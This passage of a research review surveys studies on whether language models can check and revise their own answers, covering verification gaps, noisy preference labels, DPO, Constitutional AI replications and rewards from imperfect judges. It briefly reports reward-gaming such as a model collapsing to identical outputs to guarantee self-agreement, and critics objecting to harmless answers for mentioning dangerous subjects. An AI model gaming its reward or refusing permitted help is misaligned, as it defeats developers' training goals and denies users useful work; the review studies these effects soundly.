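Liu and colleagues also report much larger gains for some Qwen 2.5 models, including a rise from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K for the version with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These gains are hard to interpret because the version with 3 billion parameters scored 85.2% before any revision, and it would be odd for a much larger model of the same family to be worse at grade-school mathematics. Badly formatted first answers could explain both the low starting score and the improvement.

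### Separate steps and newer models

Much of the sceptics' evidence is old. The figures above on debate, sentence writing, planning and answers under challenge all come from 2023 and early 2024 models, so they don't show how current models would do. Developers have since trained reasoning models to check and revise their work before they answer. Newer evidence does support the central claim that models gain little from revising their reasoning unaided. Stav and colleagues, for instance, found no clear gain on BBEH for Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

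Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, argue that models can locate their own errors much better if they write their reasoning in separate steps from the start. They tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS models from 2025, on mathematics, science and commonsense questions. Each model wrote one step at a time, and if its answer was wrong, it had to name the first faulty step. A program then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

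The models went back far enough to remove the first error in only 30 to 45% of cases with ordinary continuous reasoning, compared with 60 to 80% when they reasoned in separate steps. A model was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer when the text it continued from contained no error. The location of the first error is uncertain, however, because Samanta and colleagues took it from three stronger models, which all agreed in only 51% of cases.

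When an oracle told the models which answers were wrong, the method raised accuracy by 20 to 40%. When the models had to judge the answers themselves, they flagged 68% of the wrong ones but also a third of the right ones. Averaged over all the models, revision then made 10.9% of right answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of wrong ones. At those rates, revision would raise accuracy only for a model that started below about 36%. Taking nine judgements and following the majority didn't help. When all nine had to agree that an answer was wrong, revision spoiled fewer right answers (6.0%) but also corrected fewer wrong ones (3.5%).

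Samanta and colleagues got better results by keeping a revised answer only if the model accepted it as correct, and otherwise restoring the first answer. This excluded the most harmful cases, such as those in which the model called its answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step. Among the answers the model accepted, the break rate (right answers made wrong) was 2.5% and the fix rate (wrong answers made right) was 6.4%. With this safeguard, the method outperformed Self-Refine on seven of the eight models. But at those rates, revision improves accuracy only if fewer than about 72% of the first answers are right.

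## The view that it depends on the task

The optimists' best results come from writing tasks, and the sceptics' come from reasoning problems. Kamoi and colleagues, among others, doubt that either side can generalize from its own tasks. They think a critique is most likely to help where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a person who can't solve a hard Sudoku can still check a completed grid by looking for repeated numbers, but a person who doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't check the answer "1648" by rereading it.

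### Measuring what a check adds

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) quantified this idea by studying what developers gain from training a model on answers it has judged but not rewritten. This tests the model's judgement separately from its ability to repair mistakes.

Write f for the model and J(f) for the average quality of its answers, which on a mathematics test is the share that are right. A verifier gives each answer y to a question x a score s(x, y), and a function w turns the score into a weight. Reweighting produces a new distribution of answers, h:

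h(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(s(x, y))

In words, an answer's new probability is its old probability times its weight, scaled so that the probabilities for each question add up to one. The generation-verification gap is the gain in average quality:

gap = J(h) − J(f)

Filtering sets w to 1 for scores at or above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model corresponds to a weight of exp(s/β), which gives high scores more weight without excluding low ones. The verifier can be any model, but in self-improvement it is f itself.

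Suppose a model answers one question ten times and gets it right four times. It then judges its own answers and accepts three of the four right ones and two of the six wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers leaves five, of which three are right, so accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the gap is 20 percentage points. Suppose instead that the developers keep all ten answers but count each accepted one three times. The right answers then have a total weight of 10 (three accepted ones at 3, plus a rejected one at 1), and so do the wrong ones (two at 3, plus four at 1). Weighted accuracy is therefore 50%, and the gap is 10 points.

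The model made three mistakes in ten judgements here, but its scores were still useful. Song and colleagues note that the gap is positive whenever weight and quality are positively correlated among the answers to each question. The answers also have to differ in quality, because if all ten had been wrong, choosing among them would not have helped.

The gap describes the selected answers, and the developers still have to train a model on them. Call the trained model f′, and let ε be the largest difference that imperfect training can leave between its average quality and that of the selected answers. The total improvement splits into two parts:

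J(f′) − J(f) = [J(h) − J(f)] + [J(f′) − J(h)]

The first bracket is the gap, and the second can't be lower than −ε. Therefore

J(f′) − J(f) ≥ gap − ε

If training in the example brings the model within 5 points of the filtered answers' quality, the model improves by at least 15 points. If the filtered answers were only 3 points better than the model's original answers, the same training error could leave the model up to 2 points worse than before.

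This is only a lower limit, and a model can improve by more than the gap for uninteresting reasons. When Song and colleagues trained two Qwen 1.5 models on their own filtered solutions to GSM8K, accuracy rose by more than the gap because the models had learned to put their answers in the required format. That is why the researchers prefer the gap to a comparison of scores before and after training. (With repeated rounds, the gap shrank to almost nothing.)

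A relative version of the gap divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the filtering example, the model gained 20 of a possible 60 points, so the relative gap is one third. The relative gap makes it easier to compare a weak model with one that is already right 95% of the time and can gain at most 5 points.

### Trivia, Sudoku and school mathematics

Song and colleagues measured the gap mostly on models that had only learned to continue text, because later training might already have included some self-improvement. They sampled 128 answers to each question and had the model judge each answer once. The table shows their results for the Qwen 2 family on Natural Questions (3,610 factual questions), 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, and GSM8K. Accuracy is a percentage and the gap is in percentage points.

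| Model size (parameters) | Natural Questions, accuracy | Natural Questions, gap | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, gap | GSM8K, accuracy | GSM8K, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 3.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 5.3 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 76.4 | 4.7 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 | 81.7 | 2.4 |

On Natural Questions, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen 2 model. The researchers had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact can't produce it or recognize a wrong answer.

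The check was crude, though. The model didn't reason about the answer, but scored it by how probable it found the word "Correct" compared with "Incorrect" as a verdict. This method is unreliable for some models. On GSM8K, for example, it lowered the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 by 5.6 points. But the same method produced the GSM8K gains in the table for all four Qwen 2 models, so its weakness can't fully explain why they gained nothing on trivia.

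Sudoku should be an ideal case for self-critique, because larger grids are far harder to solve but still easy to check. Filtering raised the largest Qwen 2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, but no model well below 70 billion parameters, in any family, gained as much as one percentage point. Results also varied among the larger models. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 1.7% to 7.2% and Qwen 1.5 72B gained about a point, but Llama 3 70B lost half of its few correct answers and Llama 2 70B lost all of them.

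Song and colleagues suggest that training data contains many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku grids. If so, the gap between a model's ability to produce answers and its ability to check them depends on whether that model has learned to do the checking. The theoretical difficulty of the task would then be a poor guide to the gap, which fits what Stechly and colleagues found with graph colouring.

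Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar division with 37 models and nine benchmarks. They compared the accuracy of accepted answers with the accuracy of all answers. The improvement was larger on school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and a logic puzzle than on tests of science, social science and everyday knowledge. Their models reasoned before giving a verdict, so one-word verdicts can't explain the division here. However, the knowledge tests were multiple-choice, and choosing among listed options isn't quite the same as recalling a fact.

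Lu and colleagues group matrix multiplication with the knowledge tests, even though it is pure calculation. They reason that checking a product takes about as much work as computing it, whereas a proposed Sudoku solution is quick to check. They therefore divide tasks by whether checking an answer takes less work than producing it, rather than by whether the task involves mathematics or facts.

Even on the favourable tasks, models gained little from checking their own answers, and strong reasoning models gained almost nothing. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of solutions by Qwen 3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1 to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. A model that has already checked its work while answering may find little more in a separate check, so the gap could be close to zero even on a task that is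 very easy to check.

### Recognizing facts before recalling them

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) argues that researchers have used one name for at least three different gaps. A computational gap exists where finding a solution takes more work than checking it, as in Sudoku. An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognizing good writing and being able to write it, and nobody can measure it objectively. A factual gap is the difference between recognizing a fact and recalling it, much as people can often pick out a name from a list that they couldn't have recalled themselves.

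*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the computational argument for chains of deduction. To answer, a model must find a series of valid steps from the premises to the conclusion, while a checker only has to confirm that each given step follows. The argument assumes that the model can judge a single step reliably, but the models Tyen and colleagues tested often could not.

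To study the factual gap, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts so that they could control what the models had seen. One was that a drug named Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on them. Then they tested whether each model could supply the right answer, confirm it when shown it, and reject a wrong one. None of the test questions appeared in training.

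All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could often confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure but rarely name it when asked. This gap usually closed with more training, although it remained in the smallest Phi-4 model at the end. After further training on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, the models' ability to produce the facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off.

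In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to a fact in the training sentences and continued training. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question. But when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. None of the training sentences stated that the old answer was wrong. A developer who used such a model to check drafts written before the update could expect it to approve outdated ones.

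The researchers also looked for these patterns in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, using stock market closing values, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score about 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. The researchers found traces of the multi-verse state in pop charts, where models were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than they were to reject a random song from the top ten.

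Letting the models reason for longer barely changed recall. It made GPT 5.4 Mini more likely to accept statements, whether true or false. The share of true statements it accepted rose from 71% to 91%, but the share of false ones it rejected fell from 54% to 43%. A critic that accepts more false statements when it reasons for longer is not much use for finding factual errors.

### How far the two studies conflict

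Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions, while Davidson and colleagues found a large one. Much of this conflict arises because they measured different things. Davidson and colleagues compared a model's scores on separate tests of recall and recognition. Song and colleagues measured whether a model could improve a set of its own answers by filtering them with its own judgements. If a model recognizes a name 90% of the time but never produces it, the gap between the two tests is very large, but filtering gains nothing because there are no right answers to keep.

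The difference between two test scores can also be misleading, because a model that guesses will get half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the open ones. GPT 5.4 Nano recalled 0% of the facts and got 39% of the verification questions right, which is worse than guessing, yet its gap of 39 points was the largest in the GPT 5.4 family. Davidson and colleagues also define a version of the gap that subtracts the score expected from guessing, but these figures don't use it.

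The tests also used wrong answers from different sources. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes, while Davidson and colleagues made false scores for the basketball test by changing the true ones by up to ten points. If GPT 5.4 judged its own answers as well as it judged those scores, filtering would raise its accuracy on those games from 50% to about 87%. That estimate is probably far too high, because a model already rates its own wrong answers as plausible.

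Davidson and colleagues offer another explanation, that the models had seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough for recognition and recall to converge. This doesn't fit the accuracies well, because the Qwen 2 models answered only between 6.5% and 41.5% of the questions correctly. The explanation could still work if each model knew most of the facts either thoroughly or not at all, but the average accuracies don't show whether that was the case.

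The two sets of results can therefore both be right. Song and colleagues' results are more directly relevant to training, because they measure what a developer would gain by filtering a model's answers to ordinary factual questions. The experiments with invented facts suggest an exception for facts that a model has partly learned and sometimes gets right, but Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether self-improvement works for such facts.

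### Flaws that show in the text

Style is the main example of an aesthetic gap. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this gap is large enough to train on. They had Qwen3-4B, a small model, write several stories for the same prompt, compare every pair and choose the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, as an outside judge, preferred the chosen stories to ordinary ones, and by a wider margin when there were more stories to choose from.

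They then used comparisons by a fixed copy of the small model as the reward in reinforcement learning. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's version 70.5% of the time. This human preference is good evidence that a model's own judgement of style can improve its writing.

It worked only with some forms of judgement. When the researchers trained a model against a fixed checklist, its reward climbed almost to the maximum, but its stories did not consistently improve according to the outside judge. Some filled up with repeated phrases or stray foreign words. The researchers' own method introduced a new criterion every 100 steps, because in earlier runs overall quality had begun to fall after about that long on a single criterion. People also had to write the criteria.

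When the same researchers trained a model on health questions, having the judge score each answer separately worked nearly as well as having it compare answers in pairs, with improvements of 13.4% and 14.6% respectively. In fiction, switching to separate scores cut the trained model's win rate from 73.9% to 55.7%. Motwani and colleagues attribute this difference to the criteria, because it is easier to check whether a reply lists a treatment's side effects than whether a story has a clear plot. But a judge that can see the list still needs medical knowledge to tell whether it is complete.

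The table ranks five kinds of task roughly by how easily a flaw can be seen in the text itself. Lu and colleagues tested neither code nor harmlessness, so those two rankings rest more on argument than on measurement.

| Task | What the text shows | What it may not show | Evidence on self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Missing words, wrong tone, repetition | Whether readers will like it | Motwani and colleagues: people preferred stories from a model trained on its own comparisons |
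| Harmlessness | Open help with a crime, abusive language | Who is asking, and whether the advice is actually safe | Bai and colleagues: revisions scored as less harmful, but most drafts were bad |
| Mathematics | Every step, if the solution is written out | Nothing essential, but each step takes work to check | Song and colleagues: gaps of 2 to 5 points for Qwen 2 on GSM8K |
| Code | Unclear names, clumsy structure | What the program does on unusual inputs | Madaan and colleagues: GPT-4 sped up 36% of programs with feedback, 27% without |
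| Facts | Contradictions within the answer | Whether a name or date is right | Song and colleagues: gaps below 1 point for Qwen 2 on Natural Questions |

Researchers on both sides, including Huang and colleagues, often treat harmlessness as the easy case, and the wifi example from Constitutional AI seems to support this view.

But that example has little to do with a gap between checking and answering. Writing a refusal is about as easy as spotting the harm. The first answer was bad largely because, as Kamoi and colleagues complained, nobody had asked the model to avoid harm. To measure a gap, researchers would have to ask for a harmless reply from the start, sample several, and see whether people judged the ones the model approved to be safer. The success of Constitutional AI doesn't let us predict the result.

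Harm is also hard to detect in many replies. Advice about a medicine may be safe at one dose and dangerous at another, and a model that doesn't know the right dose will find nothing wrong with the advice. A program can look tidy and still have a security flaw. In cases like these, judging harm requires checking facts or code, so it is no easier than those tasks. Sometimes the text alone doesn't show whether a reply is harmful, because the same paragraph on a poison could help a nurse or a murderer.

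A critic can also object to a harmless answer because it mentions a dangerous subject. The loss of helpfulness in Bai and colleagues' revisions is easy to accept when most drafts are plainly harmful, but harder to justify once a developer has trained away the obvious failures, because the remaining harm is more likely to come from a wrong dose or a hidden security flaw.

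## The view that noisy revisions are good enough for training

A developer can accept that a model often misses real faults and sometimes spoils good answers, and still want to train on its revisions. Bai and colleagues did so even though many of their model's critiques were inaccurate. The argument is that someone reading a single revision needs it to be right, but training combines thousands of revisions, so they only need to be better on average than what the model already writes.

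### Averages and single answers

Fine-tuning makes the training answers more probable by minimizing the average of −log π(y | x) over the training set, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. For any kind of question, this average is lowest when the model gives each kind of reply as often as it appears in the data. If 81 of 100 revisions refuse to help with a burglary and 19 help, the best-fitting model refuses 81% of the time. One bad revision among 10,000 has almost no effect.

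Suppose 60% of a model's drafts are harmful, and revision fixes 70% of those but makes 2% of the harmless ones harmful. For every 100 drafts, 18 of the 60 harmful ones stay harmful and an average of 0.8 of the 40 harmless ones become harmful, so about 19% of the training answers are harmful. That rate is far too high for a user who relies on a single revision. But a model that learned to reproduce these answers would give harmful answers about 19% of the time, down from 60%, without anyone having to identify the bad revisions.

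Averaging doesn't help if the revisions are worse than the drafts, as in the earlier example where accuracy fell from 80% to 78%. A larger training set would only bring the model's accuracy closer to 78%.

### Wrong labels in preference pairs

In a preference pair, the typical error is a label that names the worse answer as the better one. Let η be the chance of this, the same for every pair. A preference model scores both answers, and the margin z is the score of the truly better answer minus the score of the other. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the margin into the probability that the model assigns to the correct order. Logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the order on the label, so with random flips the average loss is

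L(z) = −(1 − η) log σ(z) − η log σ(−z)

Its slope, which determines how strongly training pushes on the margin, is

dL/dz = σ(z) − (1 − η)

Before training, the two scores are equal on average, so z = 0 and σ(z) = 1/2. The slope is then −(1 − 2η)/2, compared with −1/2 for correct labels. Random flips therefore shrink the learning signal by the factor 1 − 2η, but it keeps pointing in the right direction as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The push stops when the slope reaches zero, which happens at σ(z) = 1 − η, or

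z = log((1 − η)/η)

When 30% of the labels are flipped (η = 0.3), the initial gradient is 40% as strong as with correct labels. The loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, where the model assigns a 70% probability to the better answer being better. With correct labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss. The model trained on noisy labels is therefore less confident, but it still ranks the two answers correctly.

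When two thirds of the labels are wrong, as in the earlier example of a model that starts at 80% accuracy, the best margin is log(1/2), or about −0.69, so the model learns to prefer the worse answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same loss without a separate preference model, and computes the margin from how much training has changed the probability of each answer. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) corrects this loss so that its average equals the loss on clean labels. The correction requires an estimate of the flip rate, η, and can't restore the information lost to flipped labels. The paper's upper limit on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η), and the number of pairs needed for a given quality grows by the square of that factor. At a flip rate of 30%, these factors are 2.5 and 6.25.

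They tested the method by training GPT-2 Large, a small older model, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. With ordinary DPO, the average sentiment score fell to 0.72 partway through training and ended at 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. With the corrected loss, it reached 0.99. The simple calculation doesn't predict the dip to 0.72 because it assumes the model learns only what the pairs have in common. A large model can also memorize individual wrong labels.

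The damage from random flips varied in other experiments. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO raised a model's win rate against PaLM 2-L from 48% to 83% with 10% of labels flipped, and to 80% with 30% flipped. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to flips over the same range when the pairs concerned safety. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that training still helped with 45% of labels wrong but did harm at 50%. Labels that are wrong half the time carry no information, and the calculation predicts that they have no effect, but this result shows that training on them can be worse than not training at all.

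### Random errors and systematic errors

The calculation assumes that every pair has the same chance of a wrong label, but a model's mistakes usually follow a pattern. In the example with 19% harmful answers, if revision fails at random, 30% of the harmful drafts on every subject stay harmful. Most revisions on any subject are then harmless, and a model that always gave its most probable kind of reply would rarely do harm. If revision instead fixes every harmful draft except those that recommend a dangerous dose of medicine, the training set could contain just as many harmful answers, but the model would learn to recommend dangerous doses almost every time.

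More data reduces the effect of random errors but reinforces systematic ones. Self-bias is systematic because a model that overrates its own phrasing does so consistently.

Systematic patterns can also be stronger than the signal the developer wants. If developers label every revision as the better answer, and the revision really is better in 70% of pairs but longer in 95%, the labels match length more often than quality. Taken separately, the best margin is 0.85 for quality and log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, for length, so the model would learn to prefer longer answers more strongly than better ones.

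### Constitutional AI on a small model

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025), a replication of Constitutional AI, shows both the average gain and a learned pattern. Zhang used Llama 3 8B, which is much smaller than the original model of about 52 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 of its own revised replies to harmful questions. GPT-4o then chose the less harmful of two new answers to each question, and Zhang trained the model on 5,000 of these pairs with DPO.

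The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28.

The final model also tended to end its replies by repeatedly wishing the user a great day and offering more help. Zhang traced this to the fine-tuning data, in which many revisions ended with repeated emojis. The critiques were meant to identify harm, so they would not have flagged the emojis, and the pattern was common enough for the model to learn. A few typos scattered through the same revisions would probably have done little damage.

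Zhang calls this model collapse and attributes it to the model's size. The experiment included no larger model, so it can't show that size was the cause. It also doesn't show how much self-revision contributed to the gain in harmlessness, because Zhang tested only the final model, after GPT-4o had supplied the preference labels. Zhang recommends having another model clean the revisions before training. This would remove known patterns such as emojis, but not patterns that the second model also fails to detect.

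### Pairs of weak answers

Revisions may be useful even when they are no better than what the model can already write. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two weak answers. Training on the pair teaches the model how to improve, whereas fine-tuning on the better answer alone would make it imitate weak work.

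They tested this with answers from models weaker than the one being trained. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama model. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks.

| Model and source of pairs | Before training | Fine-tuned on the better answers | Trained on the pairs | Trained on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, answers from weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | not reported |
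| Llama 3.1 8B, answers from weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B, own answers over a 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

The gains from preference training are small, but fine-tuning on the same answers lowered the score. Reversing the preference pairs also lowered it, so preference training alone doesn't explain the gains.

In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues started with Tülu 3 8B SFT, an openly documented model that averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks. Training it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its average to 63.4. Training it instead on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which was built from much stronger models' answers and GPT-4o's ratings, raised the average to 63.0.

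This experiment is also good evidence that training tolerates wrong labels. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was always better, but GPT-4o preferred it in only 80.5% of pairs. When they relabelled the pairs with GPT-4o's choices, the trained model scored 62.9, slightly lower than with the original labels.

Preference training can also exaggerate a difference much more than intended. In another test, Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. After Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer answers with three such sections to answers with two, the average rose to 81, as the model started turning almost every word into a heading. If revisions differ from drafts in a habit such as adding warnings, preference training could exaggerate that habit in the same way.

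Some pairs did harm even though their labels were mostly right. Tülu's score fell after training on answers from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model paired with answers from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter models. The probability Tülu gave to both answers also fell, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

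They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier, the student, which is a list of weights. The cosine of the angle between its weights and those of a perfect classifier measures its accuracy. The more accurate of two teachers supplies the preferred labels, and the other supplies the rejected ones. Moving the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one usually helps, even if both are less accurate than the student. It fails when the difference between the teachers' errors lines up too closely with the student's own errors, which seldom happens when there are many weights and the errors are unrelated.

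In self-revision, the errors are related, because one model writes both answers. The theorem's condition can still hold. If the student's own drafts supply the rejected labels and its revisions the preferred ones, the condition simplifies to

αc > α₀ · cos(θc, θ₀)

A cosine is never greater than 1, so for a student that does better than chance, this holds whenever the revisions are more accurate than the drafts. In this idealized setting, revisions that are better on average are enough, provided training stops before the student also learns the teacher's errors. But sceptics doubt that revisions are more accurate than drafts on reasoning problems. Most of the pairs in Geng and colleagues' experiments also came from two different models, which makes a difference in quality much easier to guarantee.

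### Sharpening what the model already knows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can improve without new information because training can make its existing knowledge easier to use. A model may give a good answer only some of the time, yet rate it above its other answers when it compares them. The researchers use "sharpening" to mean moving a model towards the answers it rates most highly.

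Write r(y | x) for the model's own score for an answer. A fully sharpened model gives the answer with the highest score:

ŷ(x) = the y that maximizes r(y | x)

In their theory, the researchers score an answer by the log probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. A model can easily compute this for a given answer, but finding the most probable answer among all possible texts can be extremely hard. One method is to sample N answers to each question, keep the one with the highest score and fine-tune the model on the kept answers, so that it learns to produce in one attempt what previously took N.

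The method works only if good answers turn up in the samples, a requirement called coverage. Fifty samples will include the best answer 92% of the time if it has a 5% chance of appearing in each one, but only 5% of the time if that chance is 0.1%. The researchers show that reinforcement learning can, in theory, get around this limit by deliberately exploring unusual answers.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 answers often gave better results than generating one answer by picking the most probable next word at each step. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers also improved performance in the cases they tried. These results support training on a model's own judgement, but they provide little evidence about whether critiques produce good revisions, because the method selects among answers and never rewrites them.

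Whether sharpening helps also depends on the kind of error. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and each possible answer has only one wording. Sharpening makes the model right every time if its wrong answers are scattered, with none appearing more than 5% of the time, but wrong every time if one popular misconception appears 45% of the time.

### Rewards from an unreliable judge

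Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate how accurate a judge has to be for its verdicts to work as a reward in reinforcement learning. They study a method that samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Let J be the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If p is the model's chance of giving a wrong answer, then

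dp/dt = −c · (J/s) · p²(1 − p)²

where c is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. A poor judge slows this down but doesn't change where it ends. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. If p is exactly 1, nothing happens, because there are no right answers to reward.

In experiments with a small Qwen model writing Python programs, the researchers added artificial errors to the rewards. As the theory predicts, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

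This makes some of the sceptics' results look less discouraging. The table shows J, calculated from the published rates, for three sets of judgements from earlier experiments.

| Judge and task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Blocksworld plans | 85% | 19% | 0.66 |
| Eight models, Samanta and colleagues' reasoning tests | 67% | 32% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, graph colouring | 4.2% | 6.5% | −0.02 |

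The models in the middle row generally made their answers worse when they revised them. According to Rad and colleagues' theory, the same judgements could still serve as a useful reward.

The theory assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. Real judges are more likely to accept a plausible mistake than an obvious one. For example, a model might be right half the time, make obvious mistakes 45% of the time and make one convincing mistake 5% of the time. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of the right answers, 20% of the obvious mistakes and 90% of the convincing ones. J, the judge's acceptance rate for right answers minus its rate for wrong ones, starts at 0.43, so accuracy rises at first as the obvious mistakes disappear. But the convincing mistake earns the highest average reward. Once it makes up most of the remaining errors, J turns negative and the mistake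 begins to replace right answers.

In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training a model on its own judgements with having it revise its answers. They tested FLAN-T5 Large, a very small model by current standards, on 12 reasoning tasks. A fixed copy of the model judged whether each answer was correct, and reinforcement learning on those judgements raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 37.1%. When the model revised its answers with Self-Refine, without this training, average accuracy was 25.5%.

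Individually weak judgements can therefore add up to a useful signal. But some of the gain may have little to do with reasoning. On a task about a table of penguins, for example, the model's accuracy rose from 15.7% to 29.8%. Guessing among the five options would be expected to score 20%, so the model may have learned partly to give its answer in a valid form.

### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers have also measured how well reinforcement learning tolerates errors by corrupting the answer key. These experiments test errors in rewards, not in self-revisions, but some use the model's own mistakes as the wrong answers, which makes the errors systematic.

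Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced some of the correct answers used in training with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did nearly as well as with all correct answers. Above 30%, the result depended on the model and the subject. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, but Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong, and so did Qwen on problems about graphs. Llama learned the wrong answers in mathematics almost as easily as the right ones. Wrong answers harmed it much less after the researchers had trained it on more mathematical text and on worked solutions.

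Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier reports that models learn well even when every answer in the key is wrong. They rechecked one such key and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right. After they removed those answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy was 1.5% lower than with clean training when 10% of the key was wrong, and 9.8% lower when all of it was. They attribute the loss to a loop of confirmation bias, in which training rewards mistakes the model already tends to make.

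The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A loss of a point or two at low noise is consistent with "nearly as well", and a model can keep most of its gains and still do worse than one trained on clean data.

Random errors are not always safer than a model's own errors. When Zhu and Kang replaced every answer in the key with a random number, the model's accuracy fell well below where it started, and lower than when it trained on its own wrong answers. A random number almost never matches anything the model writes, so this key gave no useful signal for the errors to dilute. The model's own wrong answers at least rewarded it for finishing a solution in the required format, and training on them worked about as well as rewarding the format alone.

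Correcting for errors is also harder when they are systematic. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adjust the reward using estimates of how often the checker accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, and report improvements with artificial and real errors. Zhu and Kang tried one of these corrections with half the answer key replaced by the model's mistakes, and it did no better than ordinary training, probably because no single error rate describes a checker that is always wrong about some questions and always right about others.

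Rahman and colleagues also trained models without an answer key. When they rewarded a model for its confidence, performance eventually collapsed in every setting. Rewarding agreement with the majority of the model's own answers produced lasting gains only for Qwen models that already had extra training in mathematics. A general-purpose Qwen model improved on science questions at first, but collapsed after about 500 training steps as it learned to give the same output every time, which guaranteed perfect agreement.

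## Does self-critique improve with model size?

Most of the experiments described so far used models that were small or have since been replaced, so it matters whether larger models judge their own work better. They might, because a larger model knows more and reasons better, so it should find more of the faults in any given text. But its own answers also contain fewer obvious faults, and the ones that remain are harder to find. If its answers became harder to fault as fast as its critiques improved, even a much larger model would miss the same share of its own errors as a small one.

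### Critiques of a model's own summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured both trends at OpenAI. They fine-tuned five language models of different ability on human examples of several tasks, including summarizing one aspect of a passage, judging whether a summary had a flaw, and writing a critique that pointed one out. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the setting is a video game, and the critique pointed out the omission. Each model learned all the tasks together, so it had the same knowledge as a critic and as a writer.

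The five models had different training data, which made their parameter counts hard to compare. Saunders and colleagues instead ranked the models by how well they predicted human examples held out from fine-tuning.

More than 30% of the strongest models' summaries had no flaws that human labelers could find, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries. The flaws in the stronger models' summaries were also subtler. Even when labelers had found a flaw in a summary, critics did worse if a larger model had written it. Despite this, people judged a larger share of self-critiques helpful as the models grew, so the critiques improved faster than the summaries became harder to fault.

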